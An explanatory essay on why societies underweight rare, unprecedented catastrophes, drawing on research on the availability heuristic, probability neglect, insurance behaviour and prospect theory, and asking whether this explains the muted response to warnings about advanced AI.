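# Why unprecedented catastrophes get too little attention, and whether this explains the response to AI warnings

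## What counts as neglecting a rare catastrophe

A rare catastrophe is a very harmful event that has not happened within living memory, or ever. Examples include a nuclear war between large powers, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen and the impact of a large asteroid. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have long argued that societies give such events less attention and money than the danger deserves. Jonathan Wiener (2016) called this misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks *the tragedy of the uncommons*, in a paper of the same name. Wiener is a professor of law and of environmental and public policy at Duke University and worked on environmental policy in the first Bush and the Clinton administrations, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page for his Cambridge lecture, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*.

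Some researchers and company heads warn in public that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. The psychology and politics of rare catastrophes may be one reason those warnings have not led to more action. Whether that explanation holds depends a good deal on what "neglect" means, since a society that pays little attention to a danger may be neglecting it or may have judged it correctly.

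### Commons and uncommons

Wiener's phrase plays on *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which Hardin (1968) used the example of herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it and bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so everyone keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning rules with penalties that people accept because the rules bind everyone else too.

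Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, thought Hardin was too pessimistic. He had assumed that only private property or central government could save a shared resource, but researchers have documented hundreds of communities that managed one themselves over long periods, as well as many that failed. Dietz and colleagues compare two fisheries in Maine. Lobster fishers had their own formal and informal rules, which strongly influenced state law, and nearly everyone followed them. The inshore ground fishery, for cod and similar fish, had top-down rules based on models the fishers did not believe. Compliance was fairly low and the fishery declined. The lobster rules seem to have prevented a collapse, though they probably do not explain why lobster landings rose so sharply after 1986.

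Fishers can learn in this way because they see this year's catch, try a rule, and then see next year's catch. But people with plenty of experience can still get it wrong. After a near-collapse of the northern cod, Canada took exclusive control of a 200-mile fishing zone in 1977. During the 1980s its scientists estimated that the stock was recovering, and the government set generous catch limits and subsidised new boats. Inshore fishers who were catching smaller and smaller fish doubted the estimates. The stock then collapsed, and the government stopped all fishing for it.

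Wiener argues that societies can overcome a tragedy of the commons by learning from repeated experience, but that in a tragedy of the uncommons the experience either never comes or comes once and ruins them. A society could learn from a full-scale nuclear war, for example, but too late to help most of the people who needed the lesson.

The line between the two is less sharp than the names suggest. Dietz and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a success in managing a global commons. Before the treaty, the concentration of these chemicals was rising faster than carbon dioxide's. The increase had slowed by the early 1990s and later levelled off. Nobody alive had lived through the loss of the ozone layer, but governments had measurements of its depletion and acted. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad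 Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) credits the atmospheric scientists around Crutzen, Rowland and Molina with discovering and documenting the depletion. So a society can learn about an unprecedented harm without suffering all of it, if the harm builds up slowly enough for instruments to detect it. Wiener's problem is worst for harms that arrive all at once.

### Wiener's causes and his case for precaution

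Wiener identifies three causes of the neglect. The first, the unavailability heuristic, follows from the availability heuristic, which is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can recall an example of something that has never happened, so it seems less likely than it is. The second, mass numbing, is the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows, so a billion deaths do not feel a million times worse than a thousand. The third, underdeterrence, occurs because no court could make the people who caused a global catastrophe pay for it, so the threat of liability gives them too little reason to take care.

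Precaution is the policy of acting against a harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. For rare catastrophes, Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for precaution than uncertainty, which is the usual one. Two invented cases help to show why. Suppose a city does not know whether a new road layout is safer than the old one. It can build one junction, count the accidents and remove the junction if there are too many. If uncertainty alone justified holding back, the city could never try anything new. Now suppose astronomers know quite precisely how often a large asteroid strikes the Earth. There is little uncertainty, but waiting for the first strike before building defences would be absurd, because that strike could leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

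This doesn't end the disagreement, because someone still has to decide in advance whether a given danger will produce small, survivable failures before a large one. For a new technology, that may be exactly what people disagree about. Someone who expects many small AI accidents first will treat AI like the road junction, while someone who expects the first serious failure to be final will treat it like the asteroid.

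Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. He accepts the usual assumption that the public is more alarmed only for vivid dangers that people have experienced. Presumably the difference is that experts can reason from theory and models, while everyone else has only memory to go on. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) similarly claims that people play down catastrophic and irreversible risks they have not experienced. Some history also supports Wiener. Clair Cameron Patterson built up a network of people concerned about lead in the environment, and *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* places today's specialists in asteroid impacts and AI safety in the same tradition of small, committed groups that raise an alarm early. Surveys on AI allow a more direct test of his prediction.

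Even so, Wiener does not recommend as much precaution as possible. Precaution can send effort to the wrong danger, and a measure against one catastrophe can create the risk of another, which he calls a risk-risk trade-off. For example, a laboratory might make a virus more transmissible in order to prepare for a pandemic, and the virus might get out. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, mention numerous reports of accidental releases from laboratories. They also note that very cautious regulation of new technology could deprive people of cures for diseases.

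### Expected loss as a benchmark

Neglecting a risk means giving it less attention or money than its probability and harm would justify. We can't call a response too small without some idea of the right size. The usual starting point is the expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

A hypothetical danger with a 0.1% chance each year of killing 10% of the world's 8.2 billion people would cause 820,000 expected deaths a year, a thousandth of the 820 million the event would kill. That would rank it with the major infectious diseases. But the toll would be zero in 999 years out of a thousand, and about nine centuries in ten would pass without the event, so someone who went by the record would see nothing to worry about.

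*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) states a safety rule: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price thinks recent discussion of AI has neglected this rule, and that some well-qualified commentators have neglected it too.

Physicists have broken it too. Around 2000, some members of the public worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical piece of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae to argue that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called it safe on that basis. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit by the number of people on Earth and got 120 expected deaths. The most conservative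 limit from a second group, Busza and colleagues, implied 60,000. That group's first draft had called a limit of about 1 in 10,000 a comfortable margin of error, but the group withdrew the claim after Kent objected. Kent estimated that the risk would have to be no higher than about 1 in a million billion per year to be consistent with the policy on radiation hazards, even if future generations are given no weight.

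Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The true risk may well have been zero, since most physicists found the theoretical arguments against strangelets convincing. The case also doesn't fit well with Wiener's prediction that experts worry more than the public, because members of the public were worried and experts in the field reassured them. Another physicist then noticed that the reassurance did not follow from the numbers. Whether experts worry more may depend on which experts one asks and whether they have a stake in the project.

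A benchmark of this kind is only as reliable as the probability used in it, and an event that has never happened has no past frequency to count. For example, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have called off the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, but Kent could find no calculation that would yield this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at the time, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up on the spot.

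Shulman and Thornley accept the difficulty but think it can be overcome using near misses (events that could have become disasters but did not), statistical models and trends in technology. They combine published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord into a 17% chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will kill at least 5 billion people in the next hundred years. They then estimate the value to the United States of cutting the risk over the coming decade by 0.1 percentage points. In a world of under 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies already assign a dollar value to each life saved when they assess road safety. At $7 million per life, the low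 end of the range, the reduction is worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley put the cost of a suitable set of measures below $400 billion and conclude that the United States is "seriously underspending". The measures would break even on their low valuation if they cut the risk by roughly 0.06 percentage points, so the conclusion would hold even if the assumed 0.1-point cut were somewhat too high. But it still depends on a judgement about how much the measures would reduce the risk. They illustrate the 0.1-point cut by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They call this a low bar, but no available data would settle whether the measures clear it.

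Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, makes a comparable calculation for AI alone. If a life is worth about $10 million, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. He told Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he works, that he could not name the exact sum but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

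These sums show neglect only if two conditions hold. First, spending must be able to reduce the risk, because a large expected loss with no remedy in sight justifies little besides research. Second, the probability must be about right. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is a thousand times less likely than Jones assumes will find the benefit a thousand times smaller, so by their own estimate they can spend very little without neglecting the risk.

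### Belief, priority and action

People who say a danger gets too little attention may mean that hardly anyone believes in it, that people believe in it but rank it below issues like the cost of living, or that governments spend little on it and pass no laws to address it. Pollsters can measure belief by asking how likely or real the danger is, and priority by asking people to rank it against other issues. Budgets and laws are the evidence of government action.

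These quite often occur separately. *Too Big to Handle* (Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, 2014), the announcement of a conference on why societies ignore looming disasters, listed cases in which risks were known but not dealt with. Academics and international organisations warned of growing risks in the financial system in 2006 and 2007, but no action followed. States have also failed to handle climate change and antibiotic resistance, though the dangers of both are well known. The *Global Policy* special issue that came out of the conference, also titled *Too Big to Handle* and containing Wiener's article, sums up many of these areas as "much talk, less action and only paltry gains". On a smaller scale, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that economists find individuals buy less insurance against unlikely, severe losses than classical theory predicts. A homeowner can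 believe that a flood is possible and still not buy cover. Governments can also act on risks that the public doesn't treat as a priority, as when an office tracks asteroids without voters having asked for it.

The five usual explanations for neglect are aimed at different parts of this.

| Explanation | How it works | What it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People find no example in memory and judge the event unlikely | Belief |
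| Probability neglect | People react to how bad an outcome is, with little regard to how likely it is | Priority, which may end up too low or too high |
| Scope insensitivity | People value preventing a huge harm at nearly the same amount as preventing a small one | Priority, and through it money |
| Short political terms | Politicians pay for prevention now and leave office before anyone sees a benefit | Money and law |
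| No affected constituency | No group of past victims exists to press for protection | Money and law |

Wiener's unavailability belongs in the first row and mass numbing in the third. Underdeterrence fits best in the last row because it also depends on nobody being in a position to make a claim, though its most direct effect is that companies and laboratories take less care.

The assignments are a little too neat, because people who think a danger is imaginary will also not rank it highly or vote money for it. But parliaments can ignore a danger even when most voters think it is real. So a poll in which a majority calls a danger real counts against the availability explanation, but not against either of the political ones.

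## Judging danger by what has been experienced

The availability heuristic makes some sense, because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named the heuristic and showed that it misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people thought that most of them were more common in first place, and the typical guess was that first place was twice as common. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. It is easier to think of words that start with K, like "king", than words with K in third place, like "ask".

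The participants judged their own memories fairly well, but they mistakenly treated ease of recall as if it were frequency. In a separate study, people had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes. Their guesses correlated almost perfectly with the numbers people actually produced (0.96 across 16 problems).

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no precedent, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present. People then judge the event's likelihood by how plausible the story is or how hard it was to produce, and if they can't think of one, they consider the event impossible or very unlikely. Wiener's unavailability heuristic depends on something like this being true. However, Tversky and Kahneman ran experiments only on things that can be counted, and they called some of their remarks on unique events speculation.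 They also expected people to sometimes overestimate the likelihood of very bad outcomes, such as plane crashes, because people dwell on them, and dwelling on an outcome can make it seem more likely.

### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many.

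Another 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the others that electrocution killed 1,000. The estimates below are geometric means, a type of average that limits the effect of a few extreme guesses.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, given the motor vehicle figure | Estimate, given the electrocution figure |
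|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Participants overestimated the rare causes of death and underestimated the common ones, which counts against the view that people simply discount rare dangers. They even assigned deaths to smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. But the researchers had left out obscure causes and printed the names of the rest on the sheet, so participants did not have to think of the dangers themselves. Someone who goes years without thinking about botulism can still write down a few hundred deaths when asked. The same would apply when a pollster names a catastrophe and asks how likely it is.

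Lichtenstein and colleagues also examined 184 days of a local newspaper. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide. Many later writers concluded that news coverage distorts the public's sense of which dangers are common. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, checked this by reanalysing the original data and two later data sets, from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but the public overestimated them only in the American data from the 1970s. The combined results were about seven times more probable if drama made no difference to people's judgements than if it did.

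The number of cases people could recall among their own relatives, friends and acquaintances did predict their judgements. Pachur suggests that people discount what they have seen in the media because they doubt that it is representative. His method compared the order in which people ranked the causes, so it could have missed finer distortions, and he does not claim that news coverage has no effect on how worried people are. Still, the result strengthens the case about rare catastrophes in one way. If people mainly count victims they know, news coverage cannot easily make up for the fact that nobody knows a victim of an engineered pandemic.

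### Described and experienced risks

People may overrate a rare danger on a questionnaire and underrate it in daily life because they learn about it differently in the two settings. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives vaccination as an example. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. Their doctor can read the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, probably without ever seeing a seizure. The parents and the doctor may therefore disagree about the vaccine even though neither has the facts wrong.

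To test this, Hertwig and colleagues gave each of 100 students three choices between two gambles, from a set of six. Half the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press them as often as they liked. Each press showed one outcome drawn at the true odds. When they felt ready, they chose one button for a real payoff.

One of the problems resembled buying insurance. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an expected loss of 3.2. Of those who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the share of students who chose the option with the better expected value differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was in the direction expected if the button-pressers gave the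 rare outcome too little weight, though one could easily have been due to chance.

Part of the reason is that the students stopped early. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Small samples tend to underrepresent rare outcomes more often than they overrepresent them. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the rare outcome has a 10% chance, and so should see it twice on average. Of these, 285 will see it exactly twice, 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never.

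The critics Fox and Hadar suggested that this sampling error explains the discrepancy, which would mean that people correctly weigh what they have seen but have not seen enough. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even beyond the sampling error. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe the differences between the two kinds of choice as systematic. Their 2018 review drew on 28 publications, which *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018) brings together. The dispute matters less for rare catastrophes than in the laboratory, because hardly anyone has experienced one.

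The rare outcomes in the laboratory gambles were also much more likely than the dangers discussed here. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and their rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%. Suppose a type of accident has a 1 in 200 chance of happening at a given workplace each year. The chance that someone never sees it in a 40-year career is (199/200)^40, or about 82%, while about 16% of people will see it once and just under 2% will see it more than once.

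If each person takes the accident rate in their own record as the risk, 82 in 100 will put it at zero. Another 16 will put it at 1 in 40, which is five times the true risk, and the remaining two will put it higher still. The average of these estimates is exactly right, but a majority vote would follow the 82 who put the risk at zero.

People who work for 40 years without an accident have learned less about the risk than they think. If the risk were 1 in 200 a year, about 82% of 40-year careers would be free of accidents, and at 1 in 1,000 about 96% would be. An accident-free career therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only about 1.2. It would be good evidence against a risk of 1 in 10, since fewer than 2% of careers would be free of accidents at that rate. Experience is a decent guide to frequent dangers, and people may go wrong mostly by trusting it as much for rare ones.

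In the workplace example, the 18% who have seen an accident can warn their colleagues. A global catastrophe would affect everyone at once, so either a whole generation has experienced it or nobody has, and there is usually no minority who can warn the rest. If the event would kill everyone, the people judging the risk will never have experienced it, however high the risk is.

### Floods and near misses

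Floods are rare in any one place but common enough overall for researchers to study how people react to them. Sunstein (2005) notes in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories fade.

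The rise alone would prove little, since a homeowner who discovers that water can reach her living room has good reason to insure. The decline is harder to defend, because the house is no higher above the river ten years later. Some decline may be sensible after an earthquake, since aftershocks make the following months more dangerous than usual. Sunstein does not call this behaviour irrational. Insurance is expensive, and past events are often the best available guide to future ones.

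Experience can also limit what people prepare for. Kates, a geographer whose 1962 study Tversky and Kahneman quote, described people on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed to think they needn't worry about losses larger than those from recent floods. He blamed much of the difficulty of flood control on people's inability to imagine a flood unlike any that had occurred. If he was right, several moderate floods could leave a town's residents confident but badly prepared for an enormous one.

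Judging danger by experience may mislead people more when harms multiply. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median answer was 512, and the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people work out the first few steps and extrapolate from there. Someone who has seen only the first weeks of an epidemic could make the same mistake, even with accurate figures for those weeks.

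Near misses should help people judge a danger, because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a disaster occurs only when two safeguards fail together, and the second fails one time in ten when the first has failed. There will be nine near misses for every disaster, on average. Recording each failure of the first safeguard can reveal the danger long before anyone is hurt, but people who count only disasters will see the near misses as times when the system worked.

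In work from 2011 and 2012, the management researchers Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin argued that people see a near miss as proof either of safety or of vulnerability. Those who see it as proof of safety may become less cautious after an event that should have made them more cautious.

Both readings are reasonable. If the second safeguard failed half the time, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of holding nine times in a row, so nine near misses are good evidence that it is more reliable than that. But a safeguard that fails one time in ten would hold nine times in a row in about 39% of cases, so the same record doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. People who disagree about a near miss, or about the AI incidents of 2026, may agree on what happened but not on whether luck or good design prevented something worse.

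### When talk inflates a risk

Hearing others talk repeatedly about a danger can make it easy to call to mind, even without any new harm. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call this process an availability cascade. It usually begins with a striking event. Some people voice alarm, and others who know little about the matter come to believe in the danger because the first group seems to. Others only go along in public, to win approval or avoid disapproval. Both groups add to the talk, which makes the danger still easier to call to mind and so more believable.

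This can happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose each resident of a town has private evidence about whether a waste dump is dangerous, and each person's evidence has a two in three chance of being right. They give their opinions in turn. The first two have evidence of danger and say so. The third has evidence that the dump is safe, but she reasonably supposes that two people's evidence outweighs hers, so she also says it is dangerous. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the town ends up unanimous. If the dump is actually safe, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two residents are both misled and everyone else follows them.

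Kuran and Sunstein treat the alarms over Love Canal (a chemical waste site in New York State), Alar (a chemical used on apples) and the crash of TWA Flight 800 as costly errors of this type. They also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists in government, business, the media or elsewhere who try to start cascades that serve their aims. But they think cascades can also be useful, because some campaigns overcome public inertia and start debates about long-neglected problems.

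The same mechanism can also spread reassurance. If the first two residents had said the dump was harmless, the third might have kept her worries to herself, perhaps just to avoid looking hysterical. For a danger nobody has experienced, a cascade of reassurance seems at least as easy to start as one of alarm.

Cascades of alarm seem to be unusual. Sunstein cites research by Loewenstein and Mather, who found that American concern about a risk usually follows changes in the risk itself. The exceptions included sudden leaps in concern about teenage suicide and herpes in the 1970s and 1980s. Sunstein also describes a study of rural Kenya and Malawi, where people worried more about catching HIV if even one person in their social network was very worried about AIDS. This fits quite well with Pachur's finding. Concern may depend mostly on talk among people who know each other, which newspapers can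 prompt but not replace.

Availability can't be the whole explanation. Sunstein was more puzzled by European countries' willingness to act on climate change than by the United States' relative lack of concern, since the worst harms were not yet visible to anyone. He suggests that people also roughly weigh costs and benefits, and may support action that looks cheap enough even without a memorable disaster.

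### Films and simulations

If people mostly lack experience of a catastrophe, an imitation of it might help. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that accidental nuclear war had seemed more likely to many of their readers after they watched a film about one. They offered this as a familiar observation and did not test it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that imagining an event can partly substitute for experiencing it. Sherman and colleagues, whose study Sunstein describes, told people that an invented illness was spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, like muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read about vague ones, like an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Both groups imagined a three-week case of the disease and wrote an account of it. Those with the easily imagined symptoms thought they were much more likely to catch it. A warning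 about a danger that is hard to picture may therefore do little good, even if people try hard to picture it.

Simulations have a different problem, which is that a faithful simulation of a rare disaster is mostly uneventful. Someone who tried 15 simulated years of the 1 in 200 hazard, about as many draws as Hertwig's students took, would have only a 7% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take almost 600 simulated years. A designer can include the disaster in every session, but then participants learn what it would be like and get a false idea of how often it happens, so someone would still have to tell them the odds.

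The availability heuristic allows two opposite predictions about a danger that people have seen only in films. They should find it fairly believable if a ready-made story is enough, but not if they need real cases. The Swiss data that Pachur reanalysed somewhat favour the second prediction. The number of cases people remembered from the media, which included films and novels as well as news, did not predict their judgements. However, these judgements were about familiar causes of death, for which people also had real cases to draw on. People have no real cases of an unprecedented danger, so they may rely on films instead.

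Anyone who explains public disbelief by availability should therefore say in advance whether fictional examples count. If most people in a poll say an unprecedented danger is real, that is evidence against the explanation only if fictional examples don't count.

Films could also make people worry about too narrow a version of the danger. Tversky and Kahneman thought that once people have one compelling story in mind, they find it harder to think of others. Someone who has seen a film in which a faulty computer starts a nuclear war may find that scenario easy to believe, but give little thought to a war that starts when one side mistakes a military exercise for an attack.

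## Ignoring small probabilities or exaggerating them

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people often react to how bad it would be and pay little attention to the odds. Taken alone, this probability neglect should lead to too much concern about unlikely disasters, because a one-in-a-million chance of something horrible would worry people nearly as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance. But people who ignore the odds may also treat a small probability as if it were zero when the danger arouses no feeling.

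Americans in the late 1980s seem to have exaggerated some risks and ignored others. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein 2001) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, neither of which the experts ranked at all. Radon, a gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is also radioactive, but the public put it and indoor air pollution at the bottom of its list, while the experts rated both as high risks. The agency noticed that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list rather than its experts'.

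### Cancer risks and electric shocks

In his 2002 paper, Sunstein reported an experiment that asked people how much they would pay to eliminate a small risk of cancer. Some participants faced a larger risk than others, and some read a plain description of the disease while others read a gruesome one. People offered more when the description was gruesome, which is reasonable, since a more painful death is worse. But the size of the risk also made less difference to their offers when the description was gruesome. This is the evidence for probability neglect, because if a gruesome cancer is twice as bad as an ordinary one, people should pay twice as much to avoid it whether the risk is large or small.

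*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) compared what people would pay to avoid a 1% or 99% chance of losing money with what they would pay to avoid the same chances of a painful electric shock. Anyone who went by expected loss would pay 99 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance. Participants did offer far more at 99% than at 1% to avoid losing money, but their two offers to avoid the shock were much closer together. They offered more to avoid the shock than the loss at 1%, but less at 99%, so they can't simply have found the shock worse. The mere possibility of a shock seems to have accounted for most of what they offered to avoid it.

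The choices were hypothetical. Rottenstreich and Hsee also claimed that people find an emotionally attractive prize relatively more appealing when it is uncertain than when it is guaranteed, but when Klein and colleagues tried to repeat this in 2018, they found a very small effect in the opposite direction. The page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat this finding, and none to repeat the shock comparison.

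Some later laboratory work supports the general idea. Makani et al. (2024) describe a study in which Pachur and colleagues asked Swiss students how much they would pay to avoid side effects of a medicine, such as memory loss or diarrhoea. They used each student's answers to build matching choices, some about side effects and some about money. This removes the most obvious objection, that people treat side effects differently because they are worse than the sums of money on offer. Makani et al. conclude from this and several similar studies that people make poorer decisions about outcomes that arouse strong feelings.

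Strong feelings may even lead people to value part of something more than the whole. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that consumers' hypothetical insurance choices broke basic laws of probability. In their best-known example, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, even though the second policy would also cover deaths from terrorism.

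But some people who seem to ignore the odds may just believe that the odds are high. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, thought this was why critics of nuclear power reacted so strongly to the possibility of a reactor accident. The critics had no first-hand experience of reactors running safely, and the news covered breakdowns far more than uneventful days. The difference matters to anyone trying to reassure or alarm people, because those who overestimate a probability should change their minds if they accept a better estimate, while those who neglect probability would hardly react to it. Opinion polls that only measure how worried people are can't distinguish the two groups.

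### Insurance against unlikely losses

In insurance experiments, some people ignore small probabilities and others exaggerate them. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

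People may not think hard about an expected loss of 4 cents, so McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40, which made the expected loss 40 cents. The bids still split in the same way, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding a lot, and the split lasted through 50 rounds. This isn't too surprising, because with a 1% chance of loss in each round, there is about a 61% chance of no loss in 50 rounds. Those who bid nothing would usually have seen no reason to change, and those who bid a lot could have thought they had been lucky.

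*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar result from an experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and the rest offered more than they did when they knew the exact odds. Nobody knows the exact odds of an unprecedented catastrophe, so if this result applies there too, uncertainty about the probability should increase concern. That would count against the view that the public ignores such dangers because experts can't agree on how likely they are.

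People who bid nothing may be ignoring any risk below a certain level of concern. Slovic and colleagues had found signs of this in 1977, when they asked people to manage an imaginary farm and decide whether to insure it against five natural hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss of $495, and each policy cost $500.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Share who bought insurance |
|---|---|---|
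| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

The largest loss would have cost the player the farm. Standard economic theory implies that people should be keenest to insure against this type of loss, because they can't absorb it. Instead, the players mostly insured against the loss they could most easily afford.

The original report, *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), discusses two explanations. One is that people ignore probabilities below some threshold. The other is that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so losing $247,500 feels much less than 125 times as bad as losing $1,980. Slovic and colleagues later added that people treat insurance as an investment and like policies that are likely to pay out. The farm game can't separate these explanations, because the rarest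 hazard also caused the largest loss.

Behaviour outside the laboratory fits a threshold fairly well, although it also fits other explanations. According to Slovic and colleagues, subsidies covering 90% of the premium had not increased sales of flood insurance in the United States, so price can't have been the main obstacle. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites the federal disaster agency's estimate that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. The government then paid over $1.2 billion in housing assistance, and some of the uninsured may have been counting on such help.

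Slovic and colleagues have some sympathy for people who ignore small risks. Lifts can fall, dams can burst and televisions can explode, and anyone who worried about all of these would have little time for anything else. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) model people who weigh costs and benefits correctly but still ignore risks below a threshold, because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort. A homeowner who suspects that sinkhole insurance is underpriced by a few dollars a year won't take a day off work to check. Insurers and regulators can reduce this effort, for example by telling her the probability. This is harder for an engineered pandemic, because they don't know the probability either.

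People who ignore dangers below some threshold of probability can still be badly exposed if they apply the threshold to one danger at a time. Suppose someone ignores 100 unrelated dangers because each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 9.5%.

### Where the weighting formula fails

The best-known mathematical account of how people treat small probabilities comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory people don't multiply the value of an outcome by its probability p. They multiply it by a decision weight, w(p). Tversky and Kahneman gave a formula for this weight in 1992:

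w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The number g controls how far the weights differ from the probabilities. If g is 1, each weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that g is typically 0.69 for losses.

The formula gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69), or about 0.04, so people treat it roughly as if it were a 4% chance. A 99% chance gets a weight of about 0.95, so the formula exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones.

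Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the distortion is greater for outcomes that arouse strong feelings, which a lower g would represent. If g were 0.5, for example, a 1% chance would get a weight of about 0.08 and a 99% chance about 0.83, so raising the chance of a shock from 1% to 99% would change people's reactions less than at a higher g.

If people value money in proportion to its amount, the formula implies a bid of about $1.60 against a 1% chance of losing $40. This might describe the people in the experiment by McClelland and colleagues who bid far more than 40 cents, but it can't describe those who bid nothing, because the formula never gives a possible loss a weight of zero, whatever the value of g.

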